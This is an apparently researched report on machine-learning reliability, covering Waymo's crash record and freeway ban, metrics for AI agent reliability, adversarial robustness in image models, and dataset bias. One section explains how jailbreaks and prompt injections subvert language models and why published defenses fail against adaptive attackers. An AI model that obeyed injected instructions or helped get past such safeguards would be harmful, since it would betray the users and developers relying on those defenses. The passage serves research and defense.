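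The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group separate from Waymo, also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

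By the RAND calculation, 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo has driven farther and reports a much larger reduction, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely count as evidence of a lower death rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that firm conclusions are difficult because Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, a problem Kalra and Paddock had expected.

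Despite this record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it described more than a dozen such incidents in a federal recall report (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company updated its software to handle roadworks and emergency closures better, and at the end of July it was about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

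On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" that continued despite corrective measures. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt. It then also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

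Whether Waymo's robotaxis were legally deployable in California depended on the road. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit to keep the cars off freeways. The company could still carry passengers on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

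The engineering answer is similar. On city streets, Waymo has a specified task, a great deal of evidence and a plan for failures that includes remote staff who can step in. On freeways, the stated conditions have to include construction, because freeways have construction, and the evidence there was unfavorable. Waymo knew of the problem in May, tried to fix it and put the cars back, and the same kind of failure recurred. Its crash statistics could not have revealed this, because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. A car might do that many times before it encounters a road worker. The DMV was in effect judging a different required function, whether the cars stay out of closed roads, so Waymo's low injury rate doesn't contradict its finding.

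The ban could still lead to more injuries if Waymo's freeway crash rate is as low as its overall rate, because some passengers will ride with human drivers instead. The company's figures in Sataua's article combine all roads, so they don't show the freeway rate. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets.

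Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timeline and no required failure rate. If the standard were fewer than one wrongful entry per thousand closures, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with different closures, all with the same software and no wrongful entries. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so that target seems achievable.

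### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

A robotaxi at least has a narrow task. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database, may get a different task from every user. Developers usually report the share of benchmark tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, argue that this hides much of what a user needs to know, and propose twelve measures in four groups:

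| Group | Measures | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy with the disturbance, divided by accuracy without it |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence, set against its actual success |
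| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Violations of rules, such as issuing a wrong refund |

They broaden the classical definition of "reliability" to include robustness and safety. They leave out attacks and questions about an agent's values, and they use "safety" to mean only limits on the damage when a task goes wrong.

For example, the formula for consistent outcomes gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is the share of its runs that succeed. With five runs, an agent scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also scores 1 for no successes, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from capability. A high score therefore means little unless the agent is also accurate.

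The predictability measures include calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score. Calibration is high when an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a successful attempt has higher confidence than a failed one. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the failures. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, using the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

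Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. The team ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

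Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and they tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem.

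Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

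The general finding that accuracy and reliability improve at different rates is believable because it appears on two quite different benchmarks and with models from three companies. The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on how the team weighted the measures. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team deliberately left out safety, since an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%. They also used only one software setup per benchmark, and another might give different results.

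The tests are also far too small to establish that serious failures are rare. If an agent had no serious violations in 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each), the rule of three would put the upper bound on its violation rate at about 2.3%. The true bound is higher because runs of the same task are not independent. At a rate of 2.3%, a company handling 100,000 requests a day would have 2,300 serious violations daily. It could not accept that many, so it would need much more evidence from its own service before letting an agent work alone.

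Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable in a service that issues refunds automatically, where a customer might be the first to notice a mistake.

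## Robustness to changed and hostile inputs

In 2018, Madry told Martineau that attention was moving from average-case to worst-case performance, a change in both what researchers measure and what they train models to do. In the lecture abstract *Machine Learning*, he wrote that recent advances had mostly concerned "average, or even best case, performance". His research group did much of the work on worst-case performance and published its main papers before the earliest record of the Center.

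### Average loss and worst-case loss

To train a model, an algorithm needs a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the right answer and rises as the answer gets worse. It can be written L(x, y; θ), for an input x, its label y and the model's adjustable values θ. Ordinary training looks for values that make the expected loss small:

E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over all the examples that might come from the same source as the training data. The worst-case objective puts a maximum inside that average:

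E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make. For each example, the attacker picks the change δ in Δ that does the most damage. The score averages these results over all examples, so a model can do well and still fail on every picture of some rare object.

Researchers usually define Δ by capping the size of the change in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ cap limits the change to each pixel separately. At the common setting of 8/255, the attacker can change each color value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. An ℓ2 cap limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues noted that the right Δ depends on the application. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but rotation changes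 so many pixels that neither cap would normally allow it.

Adversarial training optimizes the worst-case objective directly. For each batch of training images, the algorithm first attacks the current model. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, trims the change back to the permitted size, and repeats this several times. Then it adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered images. This takes much longer than ordinary training, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found that it also needs larger networks. Under strong attack, the best models in that 2017 paper correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A better attack might find harmful changes that these tests missed, so neither figure is guaranteed.

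### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training uses altered images as extra training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on unaltered images when they had few training images, but lowered it when they used the full dataset. They devised an artificial task to explain the drop.

In this task the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. There are also d weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. Let d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03.

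A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations on the right side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore favor the weak features over the strong one.

If an attacker can move every feature by 0.06, he can shift each weak feature against the label and change its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.13%. Nobody looking at a single feature would notice the shift, because it is tiny compared with the feature's natural spread of 1. The same shift reduces a strong feature of 1 to 0.94 without changing its sign, so a classifier that uses only the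 strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't remove the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of unaltered cases and the strong feature is misleading in 5% of them. To keep its errors to 1%, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the misleading cases. But an attacker can take any case where the strong feature is right and make the weak ones point the other way. The altered case looks exactly like one in which the strong feature is misleading, so the classifier will get at least four-fifths of these cases wrong too. It stays right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all cases. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is e, its accuracy under attack is at most e × p/(1 − p). With the same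 strong feature and 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%.

More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this example, because the conflict is part of the task. It is less certain whether photographs are like this. The example assumes that no feature is both nearly perfect and hard to manipulate, yet people seem to recognize objects well without being fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle patterns that the models use. The trade-off can also be avoided in some tasks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes a similar task where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, but only adversarial training finds it.

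It has been large in published image models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The last column compares robust models only with ordinary networks of exactly the same design.

| Dataset and cap on the change | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, under attack | Mean accuracy lost against the same design |
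|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30 models) |

Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources instead of training matched pairs, so other details of training may explain some of the difference. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. But the typical loss of four to fourteen points would matter a great deal in practice. The operator of a content filter might accept it, but a hospital would give up correct diagnoses for protection it may never need.

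### What models learn from mislabeled pictures

The weak features in the artificial task are useful but easy to manipulate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas, Madry and four colleagues looked for such features in real photographs. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if the average E[y × f(x)] is above zero, meaning it tends to point toward the label y. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. In the artificial task, the strong feature scores 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it, while each weak feature goes from 0.03 to −0.03.

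Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so the team used trained networks to separate them. To build a "robust" dataset, they first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last internal layer as the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Only the features that the robust network uses should predict this label, because everything else comes from an unrelated picture. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

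| How the team trained the network | Accuracy, unaltered | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The third network acquired some robustness without training against an attack, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. It was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network, which means the procedure separated the features only roughly.

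In their other, more surprising experiment, the team changed each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. They chose the new class at random in one version, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so every picture of a cat was labeled "deer". To a person, these pictures look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The team trained new networks on them, then tested those networks on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

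On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained with random labels was right 63.3% of the time and the one trained with the fixed rule 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned what cats look like to people would have learned to call them deer, and would have been wrong on nearly every test picture. The new network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helped it recognize real deer.

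The changes therefore contain patterns that people don't see but that predict the label. Training a model only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. This research is behind Madry's remark to MIT News that models had not solved the intended problem. According to the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's summary of his July 2020 talk to companies, he also traced models' brittleness to how they learn and how people evaluate them.

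The finding also helps explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another, since both may have learned the same patterns. When the team trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures, the designs that learned the most were also the ones that attacks designed for the original network fooled most often. Keeping a model secret may therefore protect a company less than it expects.

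### Objections to the experiments

The online journal Distill published several comments on the paper in August 2019, with the team's replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had faintly added ordinary, robust features of the new class to each picture. He trained a simple linear model using only features that provably withstand small changes. When trained on the randomly labeled pictures, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, so leakage could account for a fair part of that result. It reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule pictures. The team replied that they had created the fixed-rule dataset partly to rule out leakage, and Goh agreed that it supported their thesis.

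Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He altered images to fool one network, using ten others trained for the same task to avoid changes that they would also respond to. His ℓ∞ attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The ordinary attack fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the fresh network 52.1%. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own attack, the new network was right on only 2.5% of real photographs, because it had learned the visible objects under the wrong names. With the ordinary attack it was right on only 23.7%, or 33.2% with an ℓ2 cap. The size of the effect clearly depends on the setup, but this is not a failed replication, because his networks and caps differed from the original ones.

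Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle patterns to learn. A network had to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a large network, trained until it had memorized nearly all of its 10,000 examples, misclassified almost every square after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels too closely, which is a bug in the usual sense.

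Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. They were claiming that fixing such bugs will not remove the vulnerability as long as useful but brittle patterns remain. This is compatible with everything Nakkiran found, but much weaker than the title of their original paper.

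They also responded to Eric Wallace, who had suggested that the second network was in effect copying the first through the labels. They said this restated their own hypothesis, because copying the first network's features could help on real photographs only if those features were useful there. The answer is convincing, but it leaves open whether networks trained in different ways would find the same features useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) addressed that question by comparing several training approaches, and rejected the 2019 conclusion in its title.

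Researchers also disagree about whether robust models perceive images as people do. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the features of robust models match human perception better, which would make such models easier to understand as well as harder to fool. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this idea with images generated from four adversarially trained networks, evaluated 17 other robust models, and concluded that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories. Both findings can be true, but engineers can't assume that a model that withstands attack also sorts images as a person would.

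### Attack and ordinary change

An attack keeps the same source of examples but adds the worst permitted change to each one, while an ordinary distribution shift changes the source, for example from one hospital's scans to another's. The new scans may differ from the old ones by far more than 8 levels per pixel, but in directions that affect the model less. A model that is robust to one kind of change is therefore not necessarily robust to the other.

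In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested how much robustness to artificially altered images carries over to new, unaltered photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions covering both kinds of images. A model with higher accuracy on the standard test usually has higher accuracy on new photographs too, whether or not anyone has tried to make it robust. To account for this, they measured "effective robustness", which is a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard test score.

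Most methods for making models robust gave no effective robustness on new photographs. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied image collections, but this closed only a small part of the gap, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, predicted effective robustness on new photographs weakly at best.

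Adversarial training did help with video. Taori and colleagues took short runs of frames that look alike to a person and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points better than their standard accuracy predicted. This makes sense because neighboring frames differ by small changes, much as an adversarial example differs from its original. But adversarial training had lowered their standard accuracy so much that, for one common network design, they were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on those frames than the version trained normally.

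Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, were more optimistic. They collected four new datasets of real changes, including changes in image style, blur, location and camera operation, and found that gains on artificial tests can carry over to real ones. Training on artificially altered images helped when the real change affected texture or fine detail. It did not help with photographs from other parts of the world, and no method helped consistently. These findings can be reconciled with Taori and colleagues' results, because robustness apparently carries over when the real change resembles the one in training, and tiny adversarial changes resemble few of the changes that occur in deployment. Adversarial training can even worsen a model's performance on some of them, such as fog.

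In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested whether resistance to attack carries over to new kinds of images. They trained robust models on several kinds of images and attacked them on another. Much of the resistance remained, including in a medical application, where adversarial training reduced accuracy only a little. Visual similarity between the old and new images was a poor predictor of how much remained. A hospital that buys a robust model may therefore keep its protection against attackers after changing scanners, but it still has to check whether the model is accurate on the new scans.

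### Image models by 2026

The most robust model in Bunzel's collection for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary models. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks, which alter the images in ways people barely notice. That is considerable progress from the best 2017 figure of 46%, which came from a different test, but the model still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong. The collection ends in 2024, so a newer model may have done better.

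Even a perfect score on this test would not make a model secure, because a real attacker could make changes larger than the cap allows. Researchers study small changes because the problem is defined precisely enough to measure and because a secure model would have to withstand at least these.

### Language models by 2026

Attackers try to misuse language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for an innocent user. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that prompt injection can work because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data.

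In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones with images. They held the same view in the 2026 conference version of the paper, titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

They argue first that the attacker's objective is harder to define for text. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is small. There is no comparable test for "harmful" text, and people without expert knowledge struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. There is also no natural choice of Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make. A small cap makes sense for a picture of a cat because a large change could turn it into a picture of a dog, making "dog" the right answer. But a model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however someone phrases the request,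 so every possible text counts as a permitted input. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also retrain it.

Adversarial training works less well for text than for images because it needs a way to find the worst input. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can use the gradient of the loss to find changes that increase it. Words can only be swapped for other words, and there are practically endless combinations. Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Developers therefore train mostly against attacks they already know, and no one can calculate how much this protects against others.

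Researchers often test models by having another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defense that filters output with a similar judge may get a nearly perfect score and still let through every harmful answer the judge misses. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score, so a test must also check that the model remains useful. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

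Later experiments support the pessimism about defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and coauthors, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had usually tested such defenses on a fixed list of attacks or with weak automated searches. In the new tests, the attacker could study each defense, adapt to it and use considerable resources, and none of the 12 withstood the attacks. When the paper compared human attackers with a fixed attack, the humans succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attack in none.

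The same weakness was still appearing in November 2026. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, an adaptive attacker found 664 attacks that worked on defended models. For one model, one defense was stronger on the fixed test and another was stronger on the adaptive test, so a company that relied on the fixed test could have bought the defense that was weaker against adaptive attacks.

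Rando and colleagues also considered the objection to their view that researchers may only have moved from toy problems to the real one, which was always this hard. Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones, and layers of filters have protected users from some harm. They accept that average-case security may be improving but see little improvement in the worst case, where most models still produce harmful text under attack.

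How much a rare failure matters depends on what an attacker gains from it. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get rude jokes out of a customer-service program, its owner may be satisfied. But if the same program can issue refunds, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, then reuse and share it, so the filter's average success rate is a poor guide to the eventual losses.

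## Bias and error that come from data

Even without an attacker, a model can fail because the data it learned from misrepresent its task. When MIT CSAIL held its workshop with Microsoft, Madry gave an example of what was still wrong with machine learning: "health-care datasets are not clean". Data can have at least four kinds of fault, each of which needs a different repair. The labels may be wrong, the sample may be unrepresentative, the inputs may contain spurious correlations, or people may change how they record the data.

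### Four faults in medical data

David Sontag's chest X-rays from the 2018 symposium had wrong labels. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released 112,120 images with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist's check of the images, found that 86% of the cases labeled "emphysema" had air trapped under the skin, which doctors also call emphysema, rather than the lung disease the word usually means. Labeling more images with the same software would repeat the mistake. Experts could label the images by hand, but *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls that impractical on a large scale, and expert-labeled collections often hold fewer than 1,000 images.

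Wrong labels also distort test results. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured models trained on the NIH images by their AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. One model averaged 0.829 over ten conditions on NIH's own test images and 0.893 on another collection with more careful labels, so it was probably better than the NIH test suggested.

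A sample can be unrepresentative even if every label is right. In an example from MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a model is trained on many X-rays of older people with pneumonia but few of younger people with it, and then predicts pneumonia only in older people. The obvious fix is to collect more X-rays from younger patients.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. For example, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* reports that 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the NIH images already showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A model can score well by detecting the tube, but it would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

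Sontag's other example, Martineau reported, was gaps in patient data caused by system glitches or changes in how hospitals report. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of one such change at a hospital that replaced its record-keeping software in 2008. The old software stored heart rate under the code 211 and the new software under 220045, so a model trained on the old codes received no heart rate for new patients. The AUROC of one model that predicted deaths in intensive care fell by 0.29. When the team used expert knowledge to group 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical categories, with both heart-rate codes in the same category, the drop shrank to 0.06. Automatic ways of simplifying the data worked less well. Earlier researchers could not have seen the problem, because the public version of these records disguises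 dates to protect patients' privacy.

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) later looked for changes over time on a much larger scale, examining 242 diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures from 2015 to 2020. For each one, they trained one model on one year's data and another on the next year's, then tested both on the later year. If the newer model did clearly better, the older one was out of date. Checking only whether the older model's score had dropped would be misleading, because the outcome may have become harder for any model to predict.

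Of the 1,010 prediction tasks, 9.7% had changed for patients as a whole and 93.0% for some subgroup. The 93.0% figure is less serious than it sounds, because an algorithm had searched for the patients on whom the old model did worst. The algorithm could also use the outcome to define a subgroup, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, so a hospital could not always tell in advance which patients were affected.

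An ordinary held-out test can miss all four faults. Its images come from the same collection, so they have the same wrong labels and chest drains and leave out the same kinds of patients. A change in recording may happen only after the test.

### What a dataset leaves unsaid

Madry's slides, *Robust ML*, use the example of a model that recognizes planes. To build one, an engineer collects photographs and labels each one "plane" or "not plane". If every plane in the collection is in the air and nothing else is, a model that detects wings and a model that detects blue sky both fit the labels perfectly. The labels record which images show planes but not why, so accuracy on the collection can't distinguish the two models, even though they would classify a plane in a hangar differently.

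Madry called this "task underspecification" and the curse of trustworthy machine learning. It can occur even when every label is correct. The non-robust features of adversarial examples are another case, since they fit the labels as well as wings do. More photographs help only if they distinguish between the possible rules, for instance by showing planes on the ground and birds in the sky.

Madry objected that having engineers try to write down everything the labels leave out goes against what people need machine learning for, presumably because they use it for tasks they can't put into rules. He proposed monitoring and auditing models instead of certifying them, with tools that let people understand and control how the data affect a model's decisions.

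Two MIT studies tested whether models learn unintended rules from ImageNet and whether its labels are reliable. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues trained models on pictures with the object removed. The models still chose the right category out of nine about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of objects, the team found a background that made an ordinary model name the background's category instead. More accurate models were less easily misled, so progress on the benchmark had brought some robustness. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues examined the labels. ImageNet's makers had shown annotators one proposed label at a time and asked whether it applied, so someone who saw a terrier labeled as a similar breed had little reason to object. When the MIT team tested other labels the same way,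 for nearly 40% of images annotators accepted one of them at least as often as the official label. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several classes. In nearly a third of those, most people thought the main object was not the labeled one, yet models often gave the official label, probably by relying on quirks of the dataset.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They collected more careful labels for the test images and found that recent models had improved substantially less than the original labels suggested.

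### A rebuilt test set that was too hard

Some of the "super-human" claims in the Center's mission statement were based on ImageNet scores. In the annual ImageNet contest, a model counted as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate in 2015 as 3.57%, compared with about 5% for a trained person. But researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years, so the scores might not have carried over to new ones.

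In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. To keep the difficulty equal, Recht's team had controlled for selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows what its label names. They collected candidate images from Flickr, had about ten annotators judge each one, and chose images whose scores matched the original set's. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images scored between 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four of the ten new goldfish images from that range. The average score was 0.71 for the original images and 0.73 for the new ones, so the new set looked slightly easier, if anything.

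In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to chance error in the images' clarity scores. Ten people's judgments give only an estimate of how clear an image is, so some unclear images will score too high by chance. A pool with more unclear images will contain more of these errors. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates had not.

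Suppose ten annotators judge each image, and the team keeps images with at least seven approvals. Annotators approve clear images 90% of the time and unclear ones 50% of the time. A clear image then has a 98.7% chance of passing and an unclear one a 17.2% chance. If half the pool is unclear, the unclear share of the kept images is

0.5 × 0.172 / (0.5 × 0.172 + 0.5 × 0.987) ≈ 15%.

If 90% of the pool is unclear, the share is

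0.9 × 0.172 / (0.9 × 0.172 + 0.1 × 0.987) ≈ 61%.

A model that is right on 80% of clear images and 40% of unclear ones would score 74% on the set from the better pool and 56% on the set from the worse one, though both sets passed the same filter. Matching the images' approval counts exactly doesn't solve the problem. Among images with exactly eight approvals, 18% of those from the better pool are unclear, compared with 67% of those from the worse one.

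Using more annotators reduces the bias but never fully removes it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a share n/(n + α + β) of the rebuilt set resembles the original images and the rest resembles the raw pool, where n is the number of annotators per image, and α and β describe how scores are spread in the pool. With α = β = 2, the share is 10/14, or 71%, for ten annotators and 91% for forty.

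Recht's team could not have noticed this from the averages of 71% and 73%, because they had used the same scores to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compared the mistake to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The recorded flips of these coins look exactly like those of rigged ones, so only flipping them again would show that they are fair.

The MIT team therefore collected 40 new judgments per image, with original and rebuilt images mixed together. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. Both figures were higher than Recht's, probably because the MIT team paid annotators more and screened them. To check that these changes had not created the gap, the team also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five annotators per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points,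 as their explanation predicts.

They then estimated how accurate the models would have been on ImageNet-v2 if its images had been as clear as the original ones:

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting images by the new scores | 5.7 |
| The same, extrapolating from the effect of leaving out single judgments | 4.6 |
| Modeling the noise in the scores directly | 3.6 (± 1.5) |

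By the last estimate, the correction removed 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 69%.

The direction of the bias is well supported, since the new judgments and the old data agree. Its size is less certain, because the figure of 3.6 depends on the shapes the team assumed for the score distributions and on treating all annotators as alike. The team suspected that differences between annotators would explain more of the gap. The rest may come from real differences between the images or from models that fit the old test too closely. The correction doesn't make any model more robust. Models still perform worse on images that people find less clear, and a deployed model will receive many such images.

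### Best on average, worst for some

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads a research group on machine learning and health at MIT, was finishing her doctorate when a committee member asked whether she had checked how well her model worked for different groups of people. She had only measured its performance across all patients together. According to *The downside of machine learning in health care* (Nadis, 2022), she then found that models often did worse for groups including Black women.

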